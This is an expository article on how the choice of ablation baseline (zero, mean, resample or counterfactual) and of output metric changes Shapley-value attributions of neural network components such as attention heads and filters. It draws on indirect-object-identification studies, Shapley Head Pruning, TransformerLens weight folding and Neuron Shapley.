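# How the choice of ablation baseline and output metric shapes Shapley attributions of neural network components

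## How removing components turns a network into a cooperative game

The Shapley value, introduced by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. In machine learning, people mostly use it to explain single predictions, where the players are input features, such as the entries on a loan application, and the payoff is the model's output. A smaller body of work applies the rule to the inside of a neural network. The players are then components such as neurons, filters, attention heads or whole layers, and the payoff is how well the network performs. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied it to the 256 "expert" sub-networks of the language model Mixtral 8x7B. They found that removing one particular expert in an early layer was enough to cause a 16% drop from an average accuracy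 of 87.8%. Removing the other seven experts in that layer made no significant difference.

Calculating Shapley values requires knowing how well every subset of components does without the rest. Researchers cannot delete the other components from a network, because later components take the outputs of earlier ones as input. Instead, they ablate each excluded component by overwriting its output with a baseline, which can be zeros, an average, or the component's output on some other input. They also choose a metric to score the network's output. The baseline and metric define the game, so changing either can change which component gets the largest Shapley value.

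### Transformers and the indirect object task

Much of this work uses transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running version of this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention heads move information between token positions. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its own vector to the stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit gives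 a token a higher predicted probability.

GPT-2 small, a 2019 model still used as a standard test case, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. With the MLP layers, that makes 156 components. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) ablates these one at a time. Because the residual stream is a sum, ablating a component only requires replacing the vector it adds with the baseline vector. The effects are harder to trace, because every later component reads the altered stream and its own output changes too.

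Studies throughout this literature use indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John", the name that appears only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* and tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main metric was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. The right name had the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts, but its average probability was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to every other word in the vocabulary. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for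 the same model in its own run of the task.

### The game and its Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a characteristic function v, which assigns a value to every coalition S, that is, to every subset of the players. For a network, v(S) is the metric of a run in which every component outside S takes its baseline value. The components in S run normally, on whatever stream reaches them. So v(N) is the score of the intact network, and v(∅) is the score of a network with every component at its baseline. The Shapley value of component i is

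$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the marginal contribution of i to the coalition S. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives an equivalent definition that explains the fraction in front. If the players join one at a time, i's Shapley value is the change in v when i joins, averaged over all possible orders.

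An attention head receives its input through queries and keys, which determine which positions it attends to, and values, which determine what it copies. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) treats these three channels of a single head as players. A channel in the coalition takes its activations from the original prompt, and a channel outside it takes them from a corrupted prompt. The query channel joins an empty coalition in a third of all orders, joins both other channels in another third, and joins each of the other channels alone in a sixth. Three channels form only eight coalitions, so eight runs of the head give v for every coalition, and from these all three Shapley values. With 156 components there are about 9 × 10⁴⁶ coalitions, so anyone working at that scale has to estimate the Shapley values from a sample.

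This formula is the only one that satisfies all four of the following properties. *Efficiency* means that the credits add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference in value between the intact network and the fully overwritten one. The *null-player* property means that a component gets zero credit if adding it never changes a coalition's value. *Symmetry* means that two components get equal credit if they make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither. *Linearity* means that if v is a weighted sum of two games, each component's credit is the same weighted sum of its credits in those games. A component's Shapley value for the average logit difference over a thousand prompts is therefore the average of its thousand single-prompt values.

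Textbooks often set v(∅) to zero. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) points out that this loses no generality, because subtracting a constant from every coalition's value leaves all marginal contributions unchanged. For networks, v(∅) still matters because it depends on the baseline, so two people who ablate the same network in different ways may be dividing totals of different sizes.

### Three choices that the axioms leave open

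Sobolev's Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry, *Shapley value*, states the uniqueness theorem that exactly one function on the set of characteristic functions satisfies Shapley's axioms. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) notes that machine learning models "are not coalitional games by default", so applying the theorem to a network requires someone to define a characteristic function by choosing the players, the baseline and the metric.

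The choice of players sets the level of detail of the attribution, and it can also change the credit of a component that stays a separate player. Suppose the output is the product of three components' outputs, each equal to 1 on the prompt and 0 at baseline. The product is nonzero only when all three components are present, so each gets a credit of 1/3. If the first two are counted as a single player, the third gets 1/2, although it does exactly what it did before. Sundararajan and Najmi use this product to criticise Deep SHAP, which applies the Shapley rule layer by layer, so its attributions depend on how the network brackets the multiplication.

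Published component attributions use different baselines. Neuron Shapley replaces each neuron's output with its mean, while Shapley Head Pruning uses gates that set a head's output to zero. Metrics vary too. Depending on the metric, GPT-2 small's performance on IOI is 3.56, 99.3%, 49% or 79.7%, and a component may matter a great deal to one metric and hardly at all to another. The four axioms constrain only how to divide v once it is defined, so they don't determine which baseline or metric to use. Li and Janson likewise point out that Shapley averaging comes after the choice of ablation method and works equally well with any of them.

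Sundararajan and Najmi reached this conclusion for input features. They found that methods which all cite Shapley's theorem but treat absent features differently give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". One of their examples shows how an axiom can hold for the game but fail for the model. A model computes y² and ignores its other input, x. The data contain a rare case, x = 5 and y = 5, and two common ones in which x is 1 and y is 1 or 2. A popular way to explain the rare case defines v(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S. Knowing that x is 5 implies that y is 5, so x raises the expected output from about 2.5 to 25 whenever it joins first, and it receives half the credit, 11.25 out of 22.5. This doesn't violate the null-player axiom, because x changes the value of the game even though it has no effect on the model's output. With a fixed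 baseline value for each absent feature, x would get zero credit.

For anyone who accepts the axioms, Shapley's uniqueness theorem still excludes every other way of dividing a given game, so "meaningless" is a little strong. But the theorem doesn't determine which game to use. As a remedy, Sundararajan and Najmi add two axioms, one about changes of units and one about functions that only increase, and prove that the fixed-baseline version is unique. The user still has to supply the baseline, which they regard as useful flexibility. For example, a bank explaining a refusal could choose a baseline that matches the applicant on age and other fixed characteristics, so that all the credit goes to things the applicant can change.

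The flexibility becomes a problem when the baseline is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model with a gender feature and an all-zeros baseline. If 0 stands for male, a male applicant gets a credit of 0 for being male. If 1 stands for male, an equivalent model gives the same applicant a credit of −10. A mean baseline gives the same credit under both codings.

The question remains open for input features six years after Sundararajan and Najmi's paper. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the field and concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley methods. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight definitions of an absent feature with the same estimation procedure. No definition was best on every measure,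 and the feature rankings under a zero baseline did not agree with those under baselines drawn from data. The argument applies to components with little change, because it concerns the value function v and does not depend on the players being inputs.

### Why the baseline matters more than in a leave-one-out test

The simplest way to score a component is by its leave-one-out effect, which is how much the metric changes when only that component is overwritten with its baseline. A poor baseline can distort this score, but it enters the network at only one place. A Shapley value also depends on the metric's value when most of the network is set to its baseline.

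The Shapley value averages component i's marginal contribution over random orders in which the n components join the network. Component i is equally likely to take any position in the order, so the number of components already present when it joins is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to n − 1. For GPT-2 small's 156 components, each coalition size therefore gets a weight of 1/156, and half of the total weight falls on runs in which at least 78 of the other 155 components are at their baselines. The leave-one-out comparison, in which all the others are intact, has a weight of 1/156, or about 0.6%. The comparison in which all the others are overwritten has the same weight.

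A component's Shapley value can depend on the baselines of all the other components, while its leave-one-out effect depends only on its own baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the function (x₁ + x₂)³ at x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1. With both baselines at 0, the coalition values are 0 for neither component, 125 for x₁ alone, 1 for x₂ alone and 216 for both. The Shapley value of x₁ is the average of 125 and 215, which is 170, and x₂ gets 46. If the baseline of x₂ changes from 0 to 1 and that of x₁ stays at 0, the leave-one-out effect of x₁ remains 215, but its Shapley value rises from 170 to 215.

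Real networks give reason to expect such dependence. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output only when the heads that normally do so are ablated. A leave-one-out test would largely miss these backup heads. They also found that the model still did well on IOI when they knocked out any one MLP layer after the first, but could not do the task at all when they knocked out all of those layers together. Averaging over coalitions detects such redundancy, which is a good argument for using Shapley values. However, the credit for redundant parts then comes from heavily ablated networks, where the baseline has the most influence.

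The equal weighting of coalition sizes follows from the axioms. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes a wider family, the semivalues. One chooses any probability for each coalition size, draws a coalition of that size at random, and takes the expected marginal contribution. Semivalues keep symmetry, the null-player property and linearity. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) explains that only efficiency forces the sizes to be equally likely, and notes that people often consider efficiency redundant when they only want a ranking. *Beta Shapley* (2021) drops efficiency to value training data, and shifts the weight towards small coalitions. For network components one might prefer to shift it towards large coalitions, which would keep the network closer to its normal state. Leave-one-out is the extreme case, with all the weight on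 the largest size. With either shift, the credits no longer add up to the performance they are supposed to divide.

### Deletion and spoofing

Overwriting a component can lower the metric for two reasons, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. In deletion, the network loses information about the input that the component carried. In spoofing, the replacement inserts information. This may make the network respond as if it had received a different input, or it may conflict with what the remaining components carry, producing a combination that never arose in training and possibly making later activations incoherent.

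The paper's example is a classifier with two possible inputs, x and x′, that depends entirely on one component to tell them apart. It outputs the probabilities (1, 0) on x and (0, 1) on x′. The loss is the KL divergence, which measures how far the ablated output distribution is from the original. If the replacement removes the component's information and adds none, a sensible classifier would output (0.5, 0.5), and the loss on x is log 2, about 0.69. If the replacement is instead the component's activation from x′, the classifier outputs (0, 1) on x. The loss is then infinite because the correct label gets no probability.

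This game has a single player, the component, and its Shapley value is the drop in performance when it is removed. Under log loss, that value is log 2 with the first replacement and infinite with the second, although the component does the same job in both cases. Scoring the same runs by accuracy changes both values. The network gets half the answers right when it hedges and none with the inserted activation, so the Shapley value is 0.5 with the first replacement and 1 with the second.

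Researchers who study input features usually describe such problems as a failure to stay "in distribution", since a mix of real and substitute features may be an input that could never occur. A common remedy is to draw the missing features from their distribution given the present ones. Li and Janson argue that this framing does not transfer well to the inside of a network. A neuron's value is usually almost fixed by the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any replacement creates a combination that would almost never occur naturally. Drawing the value from its distribution given the rest of the layer would nearly restore the original, so the ablation would remove almost nothing.

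Their distinction is looser than the in-distribution test because an unnatural combination does no harm if the later computation processes the replacement just as it would the original. It is also stricter, because even a natural activation can spoof, as the one from x′ does. Since half the weight in a Shapley average falls on networks with most of their components overwritten, a baseline that spoofs can do so in many of the networks being averaged.

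### A linear example

Spoofing through clashing information requires components that interact, but the baseline can change how components rank even when they don't. Suppose a score is a + b + c, the sum of the outputs of three components A, B and C. On the prompt of interest they output 5, 2 and 1, so the intact network scores 8. Their average outputs over all prompts in the task are 4.5, 0 and 1. On a counterfactual prompt that differs from the first only in the feature under study, they output 5, −2 and 1. B's output follows the feature, A's is always large and varies a little for other reasons, and C's is constant.

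When a component joins a coalition, its baseline number leaves the sum and its real number takes its place. Nothing else changes, so the marginal contribution is the same for every coalition, and the average over coalitions equals it too. Each component's Shapley value is its number on the prompt minus its number at baseline:

| Baseline | A | B | C | v(N) − v(∅) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 − 0 = 8 |
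| Mean, or resample on average | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 8 − 5.5 = 2.5 |
| Counterfactual input | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 − 4 = 4 |

In every row, the three credits add up to the gap in the last column, as efficiency requires. A is the most important component under a zero baseline, a distant second under a mean baseline, and irrelevant under a counterfactual one. All three rows satisfy all four axioms, but each baseline measures something different. The zero baseline measures how much a component writes in total, the mean baseline measures how far its output on this prompt departs from its usual output, and the counterfactual baseline measures how much of its output depends on the feature.

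Resample ablation, which replaces the component's activation with its activation on another, randomly drawn input, shares a row with mean ablation because the score is linear. A single draw can give almost any credit, but the expected score over draws equals the score with A set to its average. The two generally differ when the score is nonlinear. Sundararajan and Najmi report the same match for input features when the model is linear and the features are independent.

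The general rule follows in the same way. Let component i write the vector hᵢ on the prompt and have the baseline vector rᵢ, and let the score be a fixed linear read-out w of the summed vectors, plus a constant. Then

$$v(S) = \text{constant} + \sum_{j \in S} w \cdot h_j + \sum_{j \notin S} w \cdot r_j, \qquad \phi_i = w \cdot (h_i - r_i)$$

In a linear model, a component's Shapley value is the read-out applied to its activation minus its baseline. This equals the leave-one-out effect, so averaging over coalitions doesn't change the result. For a given model and input, the value depends only on the baseline.

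Changing the metric breaks the rule even when the underlying sum stays linear. For example, a metric could count the answer as right, with a value of 1, whenever a + b + c is above zero. Under the zero baseline, any one component is enough to make the answer right, so each gets 1/3. Under the mean and counterfactual baselines, the sum never falls below 4, so every coalition gives the right answer and all three components get zero.

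The logit difference on IOI is close to linear at the very end of a transformer. Apart from a normalisation step, it is a linear function of the final residual stream, and w is the difference between the output matrix's vectors for "John" and "Mary". The last MLP layer therefore follows the rule except for that normalisation, because no later component uses its output. An earlier head affects the logit difference directly in the same way, but also indirectly, through the later components that use its output. Those components do not respond linearly, so the head's marginal contribution through them again depends on which other components are in the coalition.

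## Zero ablation

Zero ablation multiplies a component's output by 0. In a transformer, the zeroed component adds nothing to the residual stream, so zeroing it is equivalent to deleting it from the network (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*).

In a Shapley game with zero ablation, a gate multiplies each component's output by 1 when open and 0 when closed. The value v(S) is the network's score with only the gates in S open. The network's weights do not change.

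### Shapley Head Pruning

Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, used this game to study multilingual models, which tend to get worse at each language as they learn more of them. They suspected that some attention heads serve particular languages and add noise in the others. Their players were the 144 heads of XLM-R Base, a multilingual transformer that they had fine-tuned on English data only. With gates, the output of an attention layer is

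$$\text{MHAtt}(x,q) = \sum_{h} G_h\,\text{Att}_h(x,q), \qquad G_h \in \{0,1\}$$

where Att_h is the output of head h and G_h is its gate. The gate comes from a 2019 paper by Michel and colleagues, who closed one gate at a time. According to the survey *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), they tested all 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed very little. MLP layers have no gates in this game and always run. The empty coalition is therefore a network without attention, in which no information moves between tokens.

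The characteristic function is V(S) = M(S) − M(∅), where M is the accuracy on 512 examples in the language under study. Held and Yang subtract M(∅) so that the empty coalition is worth zero, as in textbook games. Like any constant, M(∅) cancels in every marginal contribution:

$$\bigl[M(S \cup \{h\}) - M(\varnothing)\bigr] - \bigl[M(S) - M(\varnothing)\bigr] = M(S \cup \{h\}) - M(S)$$

The Shapley values therefore stay the same, and the subtraction does not correct for a bad baseline. If zeros distort the network, the distortion remains in M(S ∪ {h}) and M(S) for every other coalition.

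Held and Yang estimated the values from a random sample of orders. They stopped following each order once fewer than half of the heads remained, to favor coalitions that include most of the network. They also stopped sampling a head once they were confident it was not harmful. The first shortcut changes what the estimate measures because it ignores the heavily ablated networks that get half the weight in a true Shapley value. The credits therefore need not add up to M(N) − M(∅).

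There is some evidence that the shortened procedure helped. When Held and Yang removed heads in order of their scores, accuracy was on average 1.6 points higher with scores from the shortened procedure than with scores from plain sampling, across all levels of pruning. With the model cut to 44% of its capacity, the gap was 15.1 points. But plain sampling may have produced noisier estimates, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from avoiding heavily ablated networks.

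The main experiment removed every attention head whose Shapley value was negative with high confidence. On XNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, this removed four to nine heads per language. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.59 points over 15 languages, with gains ranging from 0.37 points in Swahili to 3.78 in Chinese. Removing the same number of heads at random lowered accuracy in most languages. On part-of-speech tagging, only 6 of 13 languages had any heads to remove, but removing 18 heads raised accuracy in Chinese from 50.2% to 62.6%.

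Zero is a natural baseline here because Held and Yang wanted to know which heads to delete, and closing a gate deletes a head. The gains show that the scores are useful for pruning. They don't show that a high-scoring head contributes much to the computation specific to the task, because deleting a head can also hurt performance for other reasons.

### Later studies with the same gate

In *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, Fekete and Bjerva (2024) kept the gate, the sampling method and the 50% cutoff, but used the scores to describe models rather than to prune them. They trained classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa to pick the grammatical sentence out of two, and calculated the Shapley values of all 144 heads for each of 67 English constructions. They grouped constructions with similar head values into ten clusters. Six of the clusters largely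 matched between the two models, and many contained constructions that linguists also group together, such as those governing reflexive pronouns.

As a check, they closed the ten highest-scoring heads for one construction and measured accuracy on the others. In three of the six BERT clusters they tested, accuracy fell significantly more for constructions in the same cluster than for those outside it. This is decent evidence that the scores carry linguistic information. But the check uses the same zeros as the scores, so it can't show whether other heads would have scored highest under another baseline. Fekete and Bjerva acknowledge in their limitations section that zeros are out of distribution for the model, which makes it hard to separate a head's importance from the damage done by the zeros.

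Binary gates are also used outside Shapley work. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) starts with every head's gate open and uses gradient descent to choose which to close, searching for one good coalition instead of averaging over many. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses no gates and calculates approximate Shapley values for heads from the entropy of their attention patterns, a measure of how much the patterns vary. This method removes no heads and so needs no baseline, but its scores no longer divide up the model's performance.

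### Credit for a constant output

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, give a useful way to see what a zero removes. They write the output of head h at token position t on input x as

$$a_{h,t}(x) = \mu_{h,t} + \delta_{h,t}(x)$$

where μ is the head's average output over a reference set of inputs and δ is the deviation from that average on this input. Mean ablation removes only δ, while zero ablation removes both.

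Suppose a head writes the same vector on every input. Its δ is always zero, so its output carries no information about the input. Zero ablation can still give it a large credit, because later layers were trained with that vector always present in the stream. Component C in the linear example above also had a constant output, and only the zero baseline gave it any credit. With a linear read-out w, the zero-ablation credit of any head is w·μ + w·δ, and the first term can be much larger than the second.

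Whether this is a mistake depends on the question. The constant matters to someone who plans to delete the head, since deletion removes it too. But it should be left out when the goal is to find which heads identify "John" as the right name in an IOI prompt, because a constant vector can't make the preferred name depend on the prompt. Park and colleagues chose zero ablation for their experiments on mathematical reasoning, partly because their prompts varied too much to give a good reference average. They treat a large drop only as evidence that the model depends on the heads "under complete removal", not as a faithful estimate of what the heads do.

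### Where the constant is stored

The credit for a constant has a further problem, which is that it depends on how the network's weights are written down. When an attention head reads a token, it multiplies the token's vector by a value matrix W_V and adds a fixed vector b_V, the value bias. It averages the results over the tokens it attends to and multiplies by an output matrix W_O. The layer then sums its heads and adds another fixed vector b_O, the output bias. At position t, the layer writes

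$$b_O + \sum_h \Bigl(\sum_s A^h_{ts}\,\bigl(x_s W_V^h + b_V^h\bigr)\Bigr) W_O^h$$

where A^h_ts is the share of head h's attention that goes from position t to position s. These shares always add up to 1. The value bias therefore contributes the same vector, c_h = b_V^h W_O^h, whatever the input and wherever the head attends. One can set every b_V to zero and add the sum of the c_h to b_O, and the layer will compute exactly the same function.

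Zero ablation nevertheless gives different results before and after this change. Write z_h for the full output of head h in the original network, and let S be the set of heads with open gates. Then the layer writes

$$\text{before: } \; b_O + \sum_{h \in S} z_h \qquad\qquad \text{after: } \; b_O + \sum_{h \in S} z_h + \sum_{h \notin S} c_h$$

Closing a gate in the original network removes the head's constant c_h, but in the rewritten network the constant stays because it belongs to the layer. Zeroing a head in the rewritten network is therefore equivalent to replacing its output with c_h in the original. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) covers both cases by defining a head intervention as overwriting the head's output with a fixed matrix C, where C = 0 removes the head.

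Moving a head's value bias into the layer bias can reverse the ranking of heads under zero ablation. Suppose a score is the sum of the outputs of two heads and a layer bias of 0. Head A outputs 4, of which 3 comes from its value bias. Head B outputs 2 and has no value bias. With zero ablation, A gets a credit of 4 and B gets 2. If the 3 moves to the layer bias, A's output and credit both fall to 1, while B's credit stays at 2. The full score is 6 in both versions, but the score with both heads ablated rises from 0 to 3.

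The other baselines don't have this problem. If A's average output is 3.5, its credit under mean ablation is 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. After the move, its output is 1 and its average is 0.5, so its credit is still 0.5. An activation from another input also contains the constant before the move and lacks it afterwards, so resample and counterfactual-input ablation give the same v(S) in both versions for every coalition. Optimal ablation does too, because the best constant shifts by c_h.

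The move is not limited to the bias that training produced. One could give a head any value bias and subtract its effect from b_O. With a linear read-out, this could give almost any head any chosen zero-ablation credit without changing the model's outputs. This is a serious objection to reading zero-ablation credits as facts about what the model computes, because they depend on how that computation is split into parts.

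The issue arises in practice because TransformerLens, a popular library for studying the internal activations of models such as GPT-2, makes this change by default. Its standard loading function turns on the option `fold_value_biases`, which sets b_V to zero and adds the constants to b_O. According to the *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* documentation, the contribution of a value bias never varies, so it belongs to the layer rather than to any one head. A second loading function, `from_pretrained_no_processing`, leaves the weights unchanged.

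The defaults also move the bias of LayerNorm, the step that normalises each attention layer's input. The library's *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* page describes how the processing folds this bias into the attention biases, including b_V. Folding b_V into b_O then takes the part in b_V out of the heads as well.

Two people can therefore zero the same head of the same model and get different scores if one uses TransformerLens with its default settings and the other uses the original weights. The default seems better for interpretation, since there is no good reason to credit a head with a constant that could be stored anywhere in the layer. But it can mislead a researcher who is pruning, because it folds the head's bias into the layer. Zeroing the head then leaves that constant in place, while deleting the head from the original weights removes it.

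MLP layers raise a similar issue because each layer adds a bias to its output after computing its neurons' activations. Zeroing the layer's whole output removes this bias, but zeroing all of its neurons does not.

### When zero means "off"

Some components often output zero, and later layers treat that zero as a sign of absence. A rectified neuron, or ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, argue that in ReLU networks a positive activation marks a feature that is present in the input, and a zero marks a missing one. They prove that when the players are the neurons of one layer and the baseline is zero, a neuron with zero activation on an input gets a Shapley value of zero, because replacing a zero with a zero changes nothing. A mean baseline would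 usually give such a neuron some credit, positive or negative, for being less active than usual.

The result depends on limiting the game to one layer. If the players come from several layers, closing the gate of an early neuron can switch on a later one that was silent in the intact network, and that neuron can then receive credit. Setting many neurons to zero can therefore make the network behave abnormally even if zero is a normal value for each of them. Khakzar and colleagues show that silent neurons can be switched on in this way on a large scale. They built a pruning algorithm that deliberately avoids removing silent neurons and ran it on VGG-16, an image classifier. When it had cut the network to 10% of its neurons, about 69% of those left had been silent before pruning started. For a published pruning method that wasn't designed to keep silent neurons, the share was still about 8%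 when its gates started fully open.

Sparse features are a similar case. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of many features, few of which are active on any one input. If a feature is zero on 99% of inputs, zero is its obvious off state, while its mean is a value slightly above zero that it may never take.

This may explain an old result that goes against the usual view of transformers. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) compared the two baselines in convolutional networks with ReLU neurons, trained to classify small images from CIFAR-10. They ablated more and more feature maps (the grids of activations that the filters produce) by setting them either to zero or to their average over the training set. Zeroing did significantly less damage, so they used it in all their other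 experiments. A likely reason is that setting a map to its average acts like adding a faint trace of its feature to every image, whereas setting it to zero acts like removing the feature, and the network has seen many images without it.

In transformers, researchers usually find the opposite. García-Carrasco and colleagues pruned GPT-2 small for the task of predicting the last letter of a three-letter acronym. Working from the last layer to the first, they removed each component whose ablation changed the model's predictions by less than a set threshold. With zero ablation, they could shrink the model by at most about 20% before accuracy collapsed, and repeated runs gave inconsistent results. With mean ablation, they could shrink it by 33%, keeping only two attention heads and all the MLP layers, and still get every validation example right. They suggest that zeros are more likely to push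 later components outside their normal range.

Neither zero ablation nor mean ablation does less damage in general. Neuron Shapley replaces the outputs of convolutional filters with their means, and Shapley Head Pruning sets those of attention heads to zero. Yet in the comparison closest to its own setting, each method's baseline did more damage than the alternative baseline. Doing less damage doesn't by itself make a baseline right, and a network trained with dropout may tolerate zeros better than other networks do. But these comparisons suggest that neither method's choice is a safe default for other networks.

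### Resting heads and the first token

An attention head doesn't naturally output zero when it is inactive. Its attention weights must sum to 1, so it has to attend to something even when the pattern it responds to is absent. Many heads then attend to a token that carries little information. In GPT-style models this is often the first token, which the TransformerLens documentation calls a "resting position". A resting head writes roughly the same vector each time, so that vector is its off state. Folding the value bias into the layer doesn't remove this vector, because it comes from the token the head attends to.

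In the models that Held and Yang studied, separator tokens seem to play this role. The fifth head of layer six has a positive value on XNLI for Swahili and a strongly negative value for the 14 other languages. They suggest that it detects a rare Swahili pattern and adds noise elsewhere. But on 56% of Swahili inputs, every token attends mainly to separators in this head, compared with an average of 41% in the other languages. If attending to separators means resting, the head rests most in the one language where it helps. Its positive value could come from the pattern it detects or from the vector it writes while resting, and zero ablation can't distinguish these explanations because it removes both.

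Because attention heads can rest on the first token, researchers often skip that position when they zero a component in a GPT-style model. Zeroing the component there too would change the token's vector, which has unusually large activations in some models. Every later head that rests on the token would then copy a different vector, and might also start attending elsewhere. The component would get credit for preserving the first token's vector as well as for its part in the task.

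Exempting the first position preserves no information about the input if every prompt starts with the same token, such as the beginning-of-sequence marker that TransformerLens adds by default. Tokens in these models can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so activations at the first position are then identical for all prompts. The other standard baselines need no explicit exemption in this case, because the average over prompts and a sample from another prompt both equal the original activation. If prompts start with different tokens, exempting the first position leaves information about the input in place. This argument for the exemption also doesn't apply to models such as BERT and XLM-R, where tokens attend in both directions and the first position can collect information from the whole sentence.

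## Mean ablation and learned constants

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. The average comes from running the intact network on every input in the set and recording the component's output each time. The same average then replaces the component's output in every run where the component is outside the coalition, regardless of the prompt or which other components are missing.

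How much of a component's output mean ablation removes depends on the reference set. Anyone using the method therefore has to choose which inputs to average over, how many to include, and whether to average each token position separately.

### What to average over

Mean ablation keeps whatever the component writes on every input in the averaging set, so the choice of set determines what the ablation removes. Suppose a head adds 3 to a linear score when a name has appeared twice and 0 otherwise. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so the head's average over IOI prompts is 3, and its Shapley value on an IOI prompt is 0. Its average over prompts with three different names is 0, so with that baseline its Shapley value on an IOI prompt is 3. If one in ten passages of general text repeats a name, its average over general text is 0.3 and its Shapley value is 2.7.

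Each averaging set suits a different question. Averaging over IOI prompts shows which components carry information that varies between those prompts. Finding the components that detect the repeated name requires an averaging set without the repetition. Averaging over general text removes even more, including anything a component writes simply because the next word should be a name.

Li and Janson compared an average over IOI prompts with an average over counterfactual prompts, in which random names replace the original ones. Ablating a single component of GPT-2 small raised the loss by 0.0405 on average with the IOI prompts and by 0.0412 with the counterfactual prompts. Their example of a counterfactual prompt still repeats a name, which may be why the difference was so small. If both sets have the same structure and random names, their averages should be nearly the same.

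Li and Janson averaged each component's activations over 20,000 prompts, separately for each token position, so ablation keeps what the component usually outputs at that position. But IOI prompts differ in length, and few reach the later positions. If only one prompt has a 20th token, the average at that position is the prompt's own activation, and ablation removes nothing from it. To avoid this, they pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

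Averaging a component's output over all positions is simpler than computing a separate mean for each position, and it works for text without a fixed template. It also removes more information, because it erases the typical differences between positions. However, the pooled mean may be inconsistent with the other components' outputs at a given position, so the risk of spoofing is greater.

A mean ablation baseline averaged over n independent inputs has a sampling error of about the standard deviation of the component's output divided by √n. With 100 inputs, the error is about a tenth of the standard deviation. Sampling more coalitions doesn't reduce this error, because every coalition uses the same stored mean.

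### One name for two operations

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, use two kinds of mean replacement to answer two questions about how the Pythia language models learn IOI. Early in training, these models temporarily prefer the repeated name, so their accuracy in choosing between the two names falls below 50% before it recovers.

Dahiya and Blondin tested whether a particular set of heads was causing the wrong preference at the lowest point of this phase. They replaced each head's output at the final token with its average final-token output over prompts in which no name repeats. If they had used the output from a single other prompt, the model might have improved only because a name from that prompt had entered the computation as a rival. Their average covered many pairs of names in both orders and shared no names or templates with the test prompts.

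The replacement raised the logit difference in all four models tested, by 0.18 to 0.80, so these heads' prompt-specific output was making the models worse. In a further experiment, changing the name that the heads read showed that they were copying the repeated name.

The other kind of mean replacement used the average over all prompts and token positions of each sentence template. It measured how much the fully trained models depend on a head that suppresses the repeated name. Replacing the head's output with this average lowered the logit difference by 2.66 in the 160-million-parameter model, 1.76 in the 410-million one and 1.59 in the 1-billion one.

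The average over non-repeating prompts keeps what a head writes at the final token when there is no repetition, while the template average mixes the final token with all the others. If a head is active only at the last of 15 tokens, its template average is a fifteenth of its usual output there, so the ablation removes nearly all of that output, including any part that is the same on every prompt. The effect sizes aren't comparable, because the experiments also used different heads and different stages of training. But a Shapley game could use either average, and readers of a paper that reported only "mean ablation" would not know which one it used.

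### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied mean ablation to image classifiers in *Neuron Shapley*. In their main experiment, the players were the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained to recognise the objects in ImageNet photographs, and the metric was accuracy. They define V(S) as the network's performance with every filter outside S "zeroed out", by which they mean fixed at its mean output over a set of validation images. This blocks the flow of information through the filter but preserves the average signal that the next layer receives. They leave the weights unchanged, because even light retraining for every S would take too much computation.

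Ghorbani and Zou write that the credits add up to V(N), whereas in the general formula they add up to V(N) − V(∅). The two totals differ by V(∅), which is tiny with this baseline. When every filter is fixed at its mean, the network gives the same answer for every image, so it is right about once in a thousand on a test with a thousand equally common classes.

The averaging set contains images of all classes, which suits a question about overall accuracy. For a question about zebras alone, a filter that detects stripes would get credit with this set but little or none with a set of zebra images, because the average would then already include the stripes.

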